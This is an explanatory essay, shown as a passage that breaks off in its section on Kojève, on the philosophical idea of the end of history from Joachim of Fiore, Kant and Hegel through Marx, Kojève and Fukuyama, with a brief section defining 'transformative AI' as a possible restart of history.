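# The End of History and the Return of History: Hegel, Nietzsche, Fukuyama and the Prospect of Rapid Change

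## What it means to say that history has ended

The end of history is the claim, in the philosophy of history, that the large-scale development of human societies has a final form, which they have already reached or could one day reach. It does not mean that events stop. The idea goes back chiefly to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831), who understood history as the growth of the consciousness of freedom. Karl Marx adopted the idea but made communism the final form, and Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who worked in France, revived Hegel's version in the twentieth century. Most people now know the phrase from Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist who in 1989 proposed liberal democracy as the final form of human government. His timing helped, because Americans' picture of world politics was falling apart as he wrote. *Francis Fukuyama and History's End*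 (2026) recounts that they had organised that picture around the rivalry of two superpowers for nearly half a century.

Nobody has established who coined the phrase "the end of history". Hegel rarely used it, according to Nyirkos (2025) in *Historical periodization, the end of history, and the future of transhumanism*. Some writers credit the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot with coining it in 1861. Nyirkos traced this claim back through three later books and found no quotation of the phrase, only a passage in which Cournot seems to separate a historical from a post-historical condition of humanity.

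### Process, goal and ideal

In ordinary speech, history is whatever happens to people, so it could end only if there were no people left. Many of Fukuyama's first critics read him this way and cited the fall of the Berlin Wall, the killings at Tiananmen Square and the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as proof that history was continuing. Fukuyama (1992) replied in *The End of History and the Last Man* that he had meant History with a capital H, a single coherent process that takes in the experience of all peoples. Philosophers call an account of that process a universal history. A typical one runs from tribes that lived by slavery and subsistence farming, through monarchies and feudal aristocracies, to modern democracy and capitalism. Calling one society "primitive" and another "advanced" already assumes something like this process. An introduction to Fukuyama in The Conversation, an online magazine,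 suggests "modernisation" or "development" as the nearest everyday words.

Whether any such process exists is an open question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of History* lists it among the few large questions on which the field centres. Such a process could have a direction without making things better, just as ageing has a direction that few people welcome. Fukuyama acknowledged in 1992 that the process does not run in a straight line and that one may doubt whether it has made people happier.

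The word "end" can mean a goal or a stopping point, and the two can differ, since a traveller may stop before reaching the destination. In his book *Identity* (2018), Fukuyama wrote that he had meant "end" as a target or objective, not a termination. Holt quotes the passage in *Francis Fukuyama's God That Failed* and adds that Fukuyama has given conflicting accounts over the years. The 1992 book partly supports Holt, because it describes a stopping point, though events continue after it. Fukuyama explained there that the end of history, as Hegel and Marx conceived it, is the point after which underlying principles and institutions make no further progress, because people have settled all the really big questions.

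Most of the quarrels over Fukuyama depend on another distinction, between an end in principle and an end in practice. History has ended in principle if there is no better ideal of social order left to discover, and in practice if every society lives by the best one. From the start, Fukuyama mainly claimed that history had ended in principle. Fukuyama (1989) wrote in *Have we reached the end of history?* that the victory of liberalism had taken place "primarily in the realm of ideas or consciousness". Three years later he added that some countries might fail to become stable democracies and others might slide back into theocracy or military rule, but that this would not show that the ideal itself could be improved.

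### Liberal democracy and recognition

A liberal democracy is democratic because citizens choose their government in elections whose results take effect, and liberal because the law binds that government and guarantees individual rights that a majority cannot vote away. A country can have either feature without the other. In The Conversation's account of Fukuyama, liberal democracy also requires a state strong enough to enforce its laws and provide services. Fukuyama describes liberal democracy as based on the twin principles of liberty and equality, and admits that they are in tension. He thinks Europeans give up some liberty for equality and Americans do the reverse, and he counts both as liberal democracies.

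Recognition means that other people acknowledge someone as a person of worth or equal standing. A family under a military government may be well fed and safe but still resent having no say, because the officers treat them as children. Fukuyama's examples are Franco's Spain, and South Korea and Brazil under military rule. He argues that people there would have been content if they had wanted only goods and the means of getting them. On his reading of Hegel, the wish for recognition drives history, which ends in a society whose citizens all recognise one another and whose state confirms this by granting them rights. In this tradition, to say that history has ended is therefore to claim that a certain political order gives people what they most deeply want.

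### What a war between democracies would refute

Suppose two long-established liberal democracies go to war over a stretch of seabed. Thousands die, and commentators announce that history is back. Going through the claims one at a time shows which of them the war counts against.

A war between two democracies over the seabed refutes the claim that nothing grave will ever happen again, though Nyirkos remarks that nobody made that claim. The war is compatible with the claim that history has a direction, since a process can have a direction and still be violent. It is also compatible with the claim that every society has adopted liberal democracy, as long as both countries are still democracies when the fighting ends. That claim is false for a different reason, which is that durable autocracies exist, and one is enough to refute it. At first sight, the war doesn't refute the claim that no principle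 of government is better than liberal democracy either, because both sides are fighting for the seabed rather than for a better idea of government.

Fukuyama attached a further claim to his thesis. He argued that countries that recognise one another as legitimate should have much less incentive to fight, and he thought the record of the past couple of centuries showed that liberal democracies do not behave like empires towards each other. A single war between such countries would be evidence against this further claim but would not settle the matter, since they could still have some incentive to fight.

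But the war would be evidence of a defect in the ideal if the voters of both countries cared nothing for the seabed and fought because they were bored with peace among equals and wanted to be acknowledged as superior. It would suggest that equal recognition does not satisfy people. Fukuyama raised this possibility in 1992, when he asked whether people who feared becoming contemptible might return to bloody battles for prestige, "this time with modern weapons".

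Fukuyama's claim that history has ended is compatible with most wars and coups, which invites suspicion. Holt, who writes as a nationalist and a supporter of Donald Trump, complains that after each disappointment Fukuyama retreated from saying that liberalism would win to saying that it ought to, so that its victory is always deferred. The complaint would be hard to answer if Fukuyama had claimed only that liberal democracy is the best ideal, but he also made a claim that can be checked by counting democracies. In *After the "end of history"*, the afterword to the book's 2006 edition, he argued that economic growth tends to produce an educated, property-owning middle class that wants a share in government, so there should be more democracy at the end of the process than at the beginning. By 2018 the number of democracies was falling, and in *Identity and the End of History*, Fukuyama (2018)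 accepted his colleague Larry Diamond's description of the past decade as a "democratic recession". He still held that modernisation points towards liberal democracy, but he now thought that getting there was harder than he had believed in 1992 and that institutions could decay at any time.

### From the last age to a universal history

Christians expected a last age long before philosophers did. Nyirkos treats Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot in Calabria, as the central figure. Joachim matched the ages of the world to the persons of the Trinity. People lived under law in the age of the Father and under grace in the age of the Son. In the coming age of the Spirit, they would know God directly and need neither priests nor books. Joachim's followers thought the present age, like earlier ones, would last 42 generations. At thirty years to a generation, this made 1,260 years, so they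 expected the last age to begin in 1260, but the world went on much as before.

Several features of this scheme reappear in later philosophies of history. Time runs in one direction and is divided into distinct ages, and anyone who understands the logic of the earlier ages can predict the next, which will also be the best. Nyirkos goes further, claiming that every philosophy of this type is fundamentally theological. That seems too strong, and he himself warns that dividing time into past, present and future does not make someone a follower of Joachim. Even if these philosophies do have theological origins, that does not determine whether they are true. Fukuyama argues similarly in his 2006 afterword that democracy grew out of the Christian doctrine of universal human dignity, much as the scientific method grew out of early modern Europe, but that people with no tie to either origin can use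 both.

Immanuel Kant gave the expectation a philosophical form in 1784, five years before the French Revolution. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, he observed that marriages, births and deaths depend on free choices, yet the yearly tables of large countries show them following laws as steady as those of the weather. He suggested that human affairs, though confused, might also follow a regular course that none of the participants intends.

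The mechanism Kant proposed is rivalry. People have what he called an "unsocial sociability", meaning that they want company but also want everything their own way. The friction rouses them from laziness and brings out their talents, and in time it becomes so painful that they accept laws. He compared them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each has to reach past the others for light. States go through the same process. War and the expense of always preparing for it wear them down until they join a league in which even the smallest can count on security. On this account, the war over the seabed would be one more push towards union, so it would not count as an objection.

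Kant openly presented this as philosophy's version of the millennium, the thousand-year reign of Christ that some Christians awaited, except that knowing about the goal could help people bring it nearer. He wrote that experience reveals "something, but very little" of the path, and he compared tracing it to working out the sun's course among the stars from the few observations made so far. He also thought that people could approach the goal but never fully reach it, because whoever enforces the law is human too and will abuse power without a master above him. Out of wood as crooked as man, he wrote, "nothing perfectly straight can be built". He even saw a danger in coming close to the goal, because human vitality might fade in a secure union of states. Friedrich Nietzsche developed that fear much further a century later.

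The weakest part of Kant's argument is the premise that nature does nothing in vain, so that all human capacities must some day develop fully. He needed this premise to be confident of the outcome. Without it, rivalry may well still push people towards law, but that is only a hypothesis about what tends to happen. Kant partly allowed for this, since he offered universal history as a guiding thread for arranging the facts and denied that he wanted to displace the work of empirical historians.

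### What it would mean for history to return

Writers who say that history has returned mean that a period which seemed settled is over, but they may have quite different changes in mind. Some mean that great powers are again competing by force or the threat of it. Such competition spoils hopes of a general peace and may topple particular democracies, but states have always been able to fight without disagreeing about the best form of government.

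Others mean that liberal democracy has acquired an ideological rival. A rival has to offer an order that people in many countries could prefer for themselves, not just resist liberal democracy. Fukuyama applied roughly this test to radical Islamism in 2006 and judged it a lesser threat than communism, which had appealed to people across the globe and had a powerful modern state behind it. If such a rival appeared and kept winning people over, it would count directly against the claim that history has ended in principle.

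A third possibility is that technology changes how people live so deeply that the institutions that once suited them no longer do. Fukuyama listed the unanticipated consequences of technology among the four most serious challenges to his thesis. This challenge is awkward for him because he traces the direction of history to science. He says that science accumulates, which guarantees that the age of the steam engine will differ from the age of the plough. But science has kept accumulating since 1989, and if it drives history, then history can be over only if liberal democracy goes on suiting people through every new age that science brings about. McCarney points out in *Shaping Ends* that Fukuyama grants, in the closing chapter of the 1992 book, that no regime satisfies everyone everywhere and that the dissatisfied can always "restart history".

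Artificial intelligence is the technology that people now most often have in mind. The usual term for AI on the relevant scale, "transformative AI", comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He counts only those two transitions of that size in roughly the last ten thousand years. The standard is easy to underestimate, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

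Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
- It could drive the transition itself, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

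Neither definition requires AI systems to be conscious or to match human beings at everything. The short definition is about what happens to society, while the first two items on the list are about what the systems can do. Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, so there could be a period when the systems have these abilities but most people's lives look much as they did before.

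Someone who thinks that history has ended in principle could accept all of this and still expect liberal democracy to remain the best arrangement, while someone else might expect AI to undo the conditions that made it the best. Two questions underlie this disagreement. The first is whether history has a direction or a final form, and whether it has started again. The second is what these claims imply for a person who has lived only in a fairly settled age and is now asked to believe that AI will soon change the world.

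## Hegel: history as the growth of the consciousness of freedom

Hegel claimed far more for universal history than Kant, who had offered it as a guiding thread for arranging the facts. Hegel held that reason governs the world and that the course of history is therefore rational, and he tried to show this in lectures that ran from ancient China to the Europe of his own day. He gave the lectures in Berlin five times between 1822/23 and 1830/31, according to Cowley (2013), in *Karl Rosenkranz's 'Life of Hegel' 19/24*, but never published them. Eduard Gans put together the first edition in 1837, six years after Hegel's death, mostly from the notes of people who had attended, and Hegel's son Karl later enlarged it. The dispute over whether Hegel thought history had ended depends on a handful of sentences, and the exact wording of some of them may be a student's.

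In *The Philosophy of History*, Hegel told his audience that the rule of reason was only a hypothesis in the study of history, but that philosophy had proved it elsewhere. They could also treat it as the result of the inquiry to come, which he already knew because he had surveyed the whole field. He acknowledged that the world looks rational to anyone who looks at it rationally. A sceptic may take this as an admission that he found reason in history because he assumed it was there. Hegel's defence was that historians who claim only to receive the facts also bring their own categories.

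For Hegel, history is the development of *Geist*, which translators render as "spirit" or "mind". The word covers whatever exists only because people think, such as laws, religions, art and a people's understanding of itself. Hegel contrasted spirit with matter. A stone is heavy because it tends towards a centre outside itself, while spirit has its centre within itself, and he called this self-containment freedom. This freedom differs from doing as one pleases, because a person who follows every craving depends on cravings they did not choose. People who live under rational laws, and who see for themselves why the laws are right, obey only their own reason. Hegel called the laws objective freedom and the insight subjective freedom, and thought that a free society needs both.

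Hegel defined world history as "the progress of the consciousness of Freedom". The word "consciousness" is essential because he thought that not knowing human beings are free keeps people from being free. If slaves and masters both think slavery is natural, neither will build institutions without it.

### How a people's success undoes it

A seed grows into a tree without inner conflict. Hegel thought human development is harder because it happens through consciousness and will, which people at first use to satisfy their natural wants. They become proud of the life they have made and later have to struggle against it.

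The main actors in Hegel's account of history are peoples. Each people that matters to world history lives by a principle, roughly a shared understanding of what a human being is, and builds it into its religion, constitution and customs. Individuals are born into this world and take their identity from it. Hegel gave the example of an Englishman of his day, who would explain who he was by saying that his nation sails the ocean, owns the East Indies and has a parliament and juries.

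While people are building their nation, they are vigorous because they have something to achieve and defend. Once they have achieved it, habit takes over, which Hegel compared to a wound watch running by itself. A nation can last a long time in this state, but its members have lost the interest that comes from opposition. He thought that the old imperial cities of Germany had died from within in this way, and that they could then die a violent death only because of this.

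Hegel relied on thought to explain why something better should follow, since boredom does not explain it. At its height a people turns its laws and morals into a science, and those who think about their customs in general terms start asking for reasons. The customs come with none, because nobody needed reasons before. Some people conclude that duty has no foundation and look after themselves at the expense of the state. But the same thinking also separates what was universal in the old principle from its local form, and the universal part can become the basis of a wider principle. Hegel called this double process *aufheben*, a German verb that can mean to cancel, to keep and to lift up.

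In Hegel's account, a different people usually takes up the new principle. He wrote that the life of a people ripens a fruit, which then becomes a "poison-draught" that the people cannot leave alone. This image does not explain why the people who worked out the new principle should not also live by it. Hegel conceded that over long periods the whole gain of an earlier culture seems to have vanished, so that people had to start again from what they could salvage. He thought that someone who knows the goal can pick out the steps that led towards it, but he did not claim that each century improves on the last.

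### One, some and all

In Hegel's account, people in the ancient East knew only that one person, the ruler, was free, and even he was at the mercy of his own whims. The Chinese emperor acted as the father of an enormous family. The state enforced morality by statute, and subjects related to the law as children do to their parents. In India, caste took the place of the single ruler, but because people regarded caste as a fact of nature, individuals had even less standing of their own. These states left no room for a person's own judgement, and independence appeared only at their edges, as raids by lawless hordes. An Eastern empire therefore either stood still, as China did, or fought its neighbours until it fell and another repeated the same ruin, a pattern Hegel called "unhistorical history".

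Hegel traced spirit's path toward freedom through Persia and Egypt. He saw the sphinx, half animal and half human, as an image of spirit struggling to free itself from nature, and he emphasized the legend in which the Greek Oedipus solves the sphinx's riddle with the answer "man".

The Greeks knew that some people are free. A citizen of Athens obeyed the laws gladly and as his own, but without reflecting on them. Hegel loved this world but thought it could not last, because its harmony depended on people not asking for reasons. He thought Socrates really was attacking the foundation of the city by teaching young Athenians to examine what they had taken on trust, and that the jurors had some justification for condemning him. But they were also condemning a way of thinking that they had already adopted themselves. The other flaw was slavery, on which the citizens' liberty depended. Not even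 Plato or Aristotle knew that human beings as such are free.

The Romans, like the Greeks, knew only that some are free, but they replaced the Greeks' shared way of life with law. They recognised the individual as a legal person with definite rights and demanded that he sacrifice his own aims to the state's. Because such rights do not depend on who someone is, they can extend to more people than Athenian citizenship did, but they also give people little in common. Roman society broke up into separate individuals whom only an emperor's force could hold together. Under despotism people looked inward for the freedom they had lost, and Christianity gave that inner life a universal content.

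The Germanic peoples who took over the western empire adopted Christianity, and Hegel thought they were the first to know that all people are free. His "German world" includes France and England as well as Germany. At first the knowledge changed little, since slavery continued after kings converted. Hegel insisted on the difference between a principle and its application, and he called the slow work of applying this principle to political life "identical with history itself". The medieval church became worldly and lost its authority. Luther taught that each person's salvation must happen within them, and Enlightenment thinkers added that the content of belief must also stand up to investigation. In 1789 the French tried to build a state on thought alone.

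Hegel called the French Revolution a "glorious mental dawn" but also explained why it went wrong. The revolutionaries began from the wills of separate individuals, and on that basis any government that makes a specific decision looks like another faction. They also made virtue the test of a citizen, but nobody can see virtue directly, so people were condemned on suspicion, and the penalty was death. Hegel himself favoured a constitutional monarchy, not a democracy. It would protect freedom of property and person, open offices to talent and leave most of the governing to trained officials. Fukuyama's final form of government therefore differs from Hegel's, although both men start from the freedom of everyone.

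The mechanism fits some stages of the sequence better than others. It fits Greece best, because there people's thinking dissolved the customs that had produced it. It fits China worst, because by Hegel's own description China had an organised state and a remarkable written history going back to the most ancient times, yet its principle never undid itself. Hegel replied that China stood outside the real movement of history. This saves the scheme but limits it to one line of descent, from the Near East to northern Europe, so it no longer explains how peoples in general develop.

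### The cunning of reason

Hardly anyone in this history was trying to advance the consciousness of freedom. Hegel thought people act mostly from need, passion and private interest, and that nothing great happens without passion. So he had to explain how such motives could produce a rational result.

Hegel compared this to building a house. Builders use fire to melt the iron, wind to fan the fire and water to turn the wheels that cut the wood, and the finished house then shuts out wind and rain and resists fire. High walls stand because their stones press downwards. In the same way, people gratifying their passions build a society whose laws restrain those passions.

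Hegel's main historical example is Julius Caesar, who fought to keep his position against rivals who had the form of the constitution on their side. Because those rivals also controlled the provinces, his victory made him master of the empire. Hegel believed that Rome needed one-man rule by then, and Caesar brought it about while fighting for himself. Such "world-historical individuals" see the next step but not the larger process it belongs to. They seldom enjoy their success. Alexander died young, Caesar's enemies murdered him, and Napoleon was exiled to St Helena.

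Hegel calls this arrangement the "cunning of reason": passions collide and suffer the losses while the general idea stays unharmed in the background. He openly called history a "slaughter-bench" on which the happiness of peoples had been sacrificed. He also said that human beings are never mere tools, because they share in the purpose and have something of absolute worth in morality and religion. But he allowed great men to trample "many an innocent flower" on their way, so this limit does little to protect the people they harm.

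Taken literally, the phrase suggests a hidden planner, and Hegel did identify reason with divine providence. In a more modest version, which needs no planner, people act for their own reasons, their actions have unintended effects, and the arrangements that suit the conditions of the time last. This is plausible and explains how order can arise without design, but it doesn't show that what lasts will be freer than what came before. To show that, Hegel needed the premise that reason governs the world, much as Kant had needed the premise that nature does nothing in vain.

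### Did Hegel think history was over?

Readers who think Hegel believed history had ended can quote him directly. "Europe is absolutely the end of History, Asia the beginning", he told his students. He compared the Germanic world to old age, which for spirit means full maturity, and he described his own time as the last stage in history. An essay in Mere Orthodoxy, an online magazine, draws the usual inference that spirit's development had reached its last stage once people knew themselves to be free.

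These lines are weaker evidence when read in context. The sentence about Europe comes from a passage about the rising and setting of the sun, in which Hegel explains why history has a definite east although the earth is round. A few pages earlier, he calls Europe the centre and end of the *old* world. The German for "last stage", *das letzte Stadium*, can equally mean "latest stage".

Some of Hegel's remarks about America are hard to reconcile with a belief that history was over. He called it "the land of the future", where the burden of world history would reveal itself in the ages to come, perhaps in a contest between North and South America. He thought the United States was not yet a real state because discontented people could always move west. They would need a firmly organised government only once the land was full and they began to press on one another. He took the subject no further,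 on the ground that history deals with what has been and what is.

A passage near the end of the lectures is harder to dismiss as a passing remark, because it concerns Europe. Hegel describes how the liberals of his day bring down one ministry after another because each governs by some particular will, then meet the same hostility once they are in office. He says this is the problem "with which history is now occupied", and that its solution lies in the future. He also did not expect states to stop fighting. In *Elements of the Philosophy of Right*, his 1820 book on law and the state, he rejected Kant's league of states, arguing that no judge stands above sovereign states and that a league would depend on the agreement of members who could always withdraw it.

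Hegel's most famous image comes from the preface to that book, where he writes that the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, begins its flight only at dusk. He meant that philosophers can understand a form of life only once it has grown old, which is too late to teach the world how it ought to be, and that understanding it will not make it young again. In the lectures he applies the same thought to peoples, who begin to dissolve once they grasp their own principle. Hegel claimed to have grasped the principle of modern Europe, so by his own rule modern Europe was ageing, and something he could not describe would follow it.

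Defenders of the other reading have a good answer. Hegel's sequence goes from one person being free, to some, to all, and no later principle could extend freedom further because the last already includes everyone. On this view, history has ended in principle, although it continues in practice and the Americans have yet to play their part.

Several scholars blame the idea of an end of history on Hegel's interpreters. Philip Grier, an American philosopher, argued in 1990 that it came from Kojève, who had taken it from an older colleague, Alexandre Koyré. Koyré saw a tension in Hegel's early writings on time. If human time always runs ahead into the future, nobody can give a complete account of history until history has stopped. He suggested that Hegel might have believed it had, and Kojève turned this suggestion into a thesis built around the struggle between master and slave and the battle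 of Jena. H. S. Harris, a leading commentator on Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, also denied that Hegel thought history stops. He distinguished the completion of a philosophical science from an end to events.

Eric Michael Dale's *Hegel, the End of History, and the Future* (2014) makes the fullest case against the popular story about Hegel. In that story, as Campana (2015) summarises it in a review, humanity attained freedom through a political revolution that Napoleon embodied. According to another reviewer, Bunyard, Dale argues that the story owes more to Hegel's commentators than to Hegel. The book traces it through Nietzsche, who attacked Hegel for encouraging people to think they lived at the end of history, and through Engels and Kojève. Dale also places Hegel in the tradition of Aristotle, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In that tradition a thing's purpose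 lies within its own development, as an acorn's does, so one can speak of a goal without saying when it will be reached.

Nyirkos replies that Hegel's refusal on principle to discuss the future only confirms that for him philosophy could grasp no further development, which is why so many readers took him to be announcing an end. But Hegel's refusal limits what philosophers can know and leaves open what will happen. His followers also could not agree on what the final order was. VoegelinView's *Freeing Hegel from Kojève* notes that the Right Hegelians found it in Prussia, the Left Hegelians in world communism, and others in liberalism. If Hegel had announced a final order, his closest readers should have had less trouble identifying it.

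In *Does history make sense?*, Pinkard starts from justice, the aim he finds at work in Hegel's history. He distinguishes finite from infinite ends, in a passage quoted by a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A finite end, such as catching a train, expires when someone achieves it. An infinite end, such as staying healthy, is never finally accomplished and needs continual effort. Justice is an infinite end, and in modern times people have come to understand it as freedom for all. We can see this only in retrospect, because no one in Athens was aiming at the modern state.

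Unlike some recent readers, McGowan (2017) holds that history does end for Hegel. It ends with the discovery, brought by Christianity, that even God does not escape contradiction. McGowan argues that authority works only while it appears whole and free of contradiction, so this discovery frees people from divine authority. He bases this on reading the lectures through the *Science of Logic*, Hegel's book on the basic forms of thought, and calls the lectures Hegel's least representative work. His reading is a possible account of Hegel's system, but a weaker guide to what Hegel told his students about Europe.

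Hegel's texts best support Pinkard's reading. Grier, Harris and Dale are right that Hegel announced no end to events, wars or political invention, but they say less about the lack of a fourth term after one, some and all are free. Hegel treated the freedom of all as a principle that no later age would replace. Pinkard can accept this and still hold that the work of living up to it is unfinished. But he makes history's path contingent, whereas Hegel spoke of necessity and of God's work, so Pinkard is partly correcting Hegel as well as interpreting him.

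### Marx, Popper and Löwith

Karl Marx kept Hegel's idea that history develops through conflict but gave a different account of what drives it. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), he argued that the way people produce what they need shapes their law, politics and ideas. As their tools and skills improve, these come into conflict with the existing forms of property, and a period of social revolution begins. A Marxist would therefore explain the fall of Athens by looking at who owned the land and the slaves, rather than at Socrates' questions. Marx thought humanity's real history would begin only after capitalism, and he counted everything before that as prehistory.

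Hegel was less open to this objection than his vocabulary suggests, because he also gave material explanations. He explained American politics by the supply of free land, and said the French Revolution would not have happened if the forests of Germany had still existed. He traced the first discontent in France to crushing taxes that paid for the court's luxury. But he thought the French acted on ideas that the Germans only discussed because Germany had already had its Reformation. Marx would have looked instead to the strength of the two countries' middle classes. Their disagreement is partly factual, and the answer may differ from case to case. Hardship can explain why people revolt without explaining why they demand equal rights rather than a kinder king.

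Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, attacked the idea of a law of historical development. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, since anyone who could would already know it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. The argument is strong against anyone who forecasts the future from a supposed law, as many Marxists did. It does not apply directly to Hegel, because he declined to forecast and thought that philosophy understands an era only as it ends.

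Popper also argued that human history is a single process and that we cannot test a law on one case. This objection does apply to Hegel, who said that each step was necessary but worked this out after the event. He had no second history in which to check whether Rome had to follow Greece. His account may still make sense of what happened, but "necessary" then has to mean something weaker, for instance that the later institution solved a problem the earlier one had created.

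The German philosopher Karl Löwith objected in *Meaning in History* (1949) that philosophies of this type are Christian hope in secular form, because they keep the expectation of a final fulfilment but remove the God who was to bring it about. This would hardly have troubled Hegel, who called his lectures a theodicy, a justification of God in the face of evil. Nyirkos quotes him as saying that the recognition of God as a Trinity is the axis on which world history turns. Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied to Löwith in 1966 that the idea of progress need not be a disguised form of the last judgement, because the last judgement breaks into history from outside, while progress grows out of what people are already doing.

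Blumenberg's answer fits ordinary ideas of progress better than it fits Hegel, who wanted to show that evil had been worth it. A reader without Hegel's faith can accept that people have slowly learned to regard everyone as free, often from the failure of earlier institutions, but has no reason to conclude that this justifies the slaughter.

### The peoples Hegel left out

Hegel's scheme ranks peoples crudely. He called Africa south of the Sahara "no historical part of the World", with no development to show, and said its inhabitants had no sense of God, law or their own worth. His evidence came from missionaries and travellers, and he repeated stories of cannibal markets and of a king of Dahomey with 3,333 wives. He wrote that the indigenous cultures of America had to expire as soon as spirit approached them. He said slavery was unjust in itself because the essence of humanity is freedom,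 but he recommended abolishing it gradually, arguing that people first had to mature.

Hegel counted a people as having a history only if it had a state. He noted that the German word for history means both what happened and the telling of it, and argued that the two arise together in a state, where general laws give people a reason to keep records. Peoples without a state may have had wars, migrations and highly developed languages, but he placed all of this before history began. There is some truth in this as an account of where written records come from, but it is a poor test of whether a society has developed. Hegel also applied it unfairly. Ethiopia had royal chronicles centuries before he lectured, and scholars in Timbuktu wrote a history of the Songhay empire in the seventeenth century.

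His defenders reply that one can drop these passages and keep the principle, since the claim that human beings as such are free rules out any ranking of peoples by nature. Richard Bourke's *Hegel's World Revolutions* (2023) is a recent defence of the larger story, and Franco (2025), in a paper of the same title, says that Bourke presents modern history as an imperfect but continuous liberation. Bernasconi, in *Hegel and Egypt's African Element*, denies that the racist passages can be dropped so easily. He argues that Hegel needed his caricature of Africans because it supplied the African element in Egypt, which produced the contradiction through which the Persian empire gave way to Greece. If Bernasconi is right, removing the caricature also removes Hegel's explanation of the passage from the East to Greece, on which the rest of the sequence depends. Hegel could then no longer claim to have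 shown that Europeans had to reach the principle that everyone is free by this route, though the principle itself could survive, because its truth does not depend on how they came to believe it.

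## Kojève and Strauss: the claim that history ended in 1806

Hegel's readers argued over whether history had ended, and Alexandre Kojève dated its end to 14 October 1806, when Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena. Kojève, who had studied in Germany, took over Koyré's seminar on Hegel in Paris in 1933. Until 1939 he taught the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel's account of how consciousness develops, to an audience that included the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and the writer Georges Bataille. The novelist Raymond Queneau edited the lectures as *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (1947). By then Kojève had joined the French economics ministry, where he became a leading architect of the European Economic Community, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève*. His reading of Hegel drew on Marx's idea that people make themselves by working and Martin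 Heidegger's idea that human beings live in the knowledge that they will die.

### From desire to the equal citizen

Kojève's argument starts from hunger. A hungry animal destroys or changes its food by eating it, and its sense of itself is limited to such wants. Human beings also want biologically useless things, such as a medal or the enemy's flag, because other people want them. Above all, they want to be wanted, as a lover wants the other person's desire and not only their body. Kojève reasoned that wanting to be desired means wanting the other person to "recognize" one's value, and he traced every distinctively human desire back to this one.

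Suppose that two people each demand recognition from the other and neither will give it. Each can prove that he cares about more than staying alive only by risking his life, so they fight. Riley (1981), in *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève*, emphasises that they have no biological need to do so, and Kojève called it a fight for "pure prestige". If one of them dies, the survivor gets no recognition, because a corpse cannot give it. But if one fears death enough to give in, he becomes the slave and works for the other.

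The slave acknowledges the master's worth, but the master regards the slave as a thing and so sets no value on his opinion. The acknowledgment is also forced, which makes it worth little. The master can live in comfort, but he never gets the recognition he risked his life for. Kojève called mastery "an existential impasse".

The slave can change through work. When he prepares a meal for someone else, he has to restrain his appetite and shape the material according to an idea. He acquires skills, transforms the natural world and sees in it the results of his own powers. He also forms an idea of freedom long before he dares to fight for it. In the meantime he consoles himself with what Kojève called slave ideologies. For the Stoics, the slave Epictetus and the emperor Marcus Aurelius were equals in wisdom, so being enslaved did not matter. Christians held that everyone is equal before God,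 which left earthly masters in place and made God another master. In the version in *Global Governance and Justice* (Frost, 2023), capital later becomes a master too, though it helps the worker to conquer nature.

The struggle ends when the slaves overcome their fear of death and fight for a society in which all citizens recognise one another. Each then receives recognition from people whose judgement he respects, and nobody has a reason to start the fight again.

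Kojève's claim that masters cannot get the recognition they want from one another is weaker than it looks. He argued that a master would rather die than acknowledge anyone else, so two masters can only fight until one is dead. That describes duellists better than the citizens of Athens, who acknowledged one another every day in the assembly while their slaves worked. If the members of an aristocracy can satisfy one another's desire for recognition, the pressure for equality has to come entirely from below, and it may fail.

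### The universal homogeneous state

Kojève called the final political order the universal homogeneous state. It is universal because it includes all of humanity, so nobody is worse off for being born in the wrong country. It is homogeneous because class, race and sex give nobody a higher standing. He traced the two parts of the idea to Alexander the Great and St Paul. Alexander wanted an empire that would override the boundaries between peoples, but he shared the pagan belief that people differ in their natures. Paul preached the equality of all believers but placed its fulfilment in another world. Kojève's state would combine Alexander's empire with Paul's equality and achieve both on earth.

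During the Second World War, Kojève also argued for this state from the nature of justice, in a long manuscript that Frost later helped to translate. A legal case needs a third person who settles a dispute between two others without having a stake in it. Kojève's test of such a judge was that anyone could take his place and would decide the same way. Judges in existing states fail the test because they come from a ruling group in one society at one time. Kojève thought judges could pass it only in a world state that was also homogeneous. Such a state would have no other societies outside it and no groups with hostile interests within it. He thought it would therefore not change, so it would not matter when a judge lived. Politics in the usual sense would stop, since it requires enemies abroad and a division between rulers and ruled at home, and officials would have only administrative tasks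 left. Frost sees an early sketch of this state in the European Union, whose court can set aside the acts of member states. However, members can also leave, as Britain did in 2020.

### Why Jena, and what came after

For Kojève, Napoleon's soldiers combined the roles of master and slave. They were workers who risked their lives like masters, and they did so for a society of equal citizens. At Jena they defeated an old monarchy and carried the principles of the French Revolution into Germany. Hegel was finishing the *Phenomenology* in the same town that week. On Kojève's reading, the final order had appeared just as a philosopher became able to understand it. By 1937, according to *Kojève's letter to Stalin*, he was presenting Napoleon's empire as the first modern version of the universal homogeneous state.

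In a "Note to the Second Edition" of his lectures, Kojève explained how history could have ended in 1806 despite everything that has happened since. At Jena, he wrote, "the vanguard of humanity virtually attained" the goal of historical development, and everything since had been "an extension in space" of the revolution. Roughly, he thought that resistance could delay the revolution's spread but not change its content. In his view, the two world wars brought backward countries into line with the most advanced. He counted the communist revolutions in Russia and China as part of the same process, along with the independence of Togoland and the democratisation of Germany "by way of Hitlerism".

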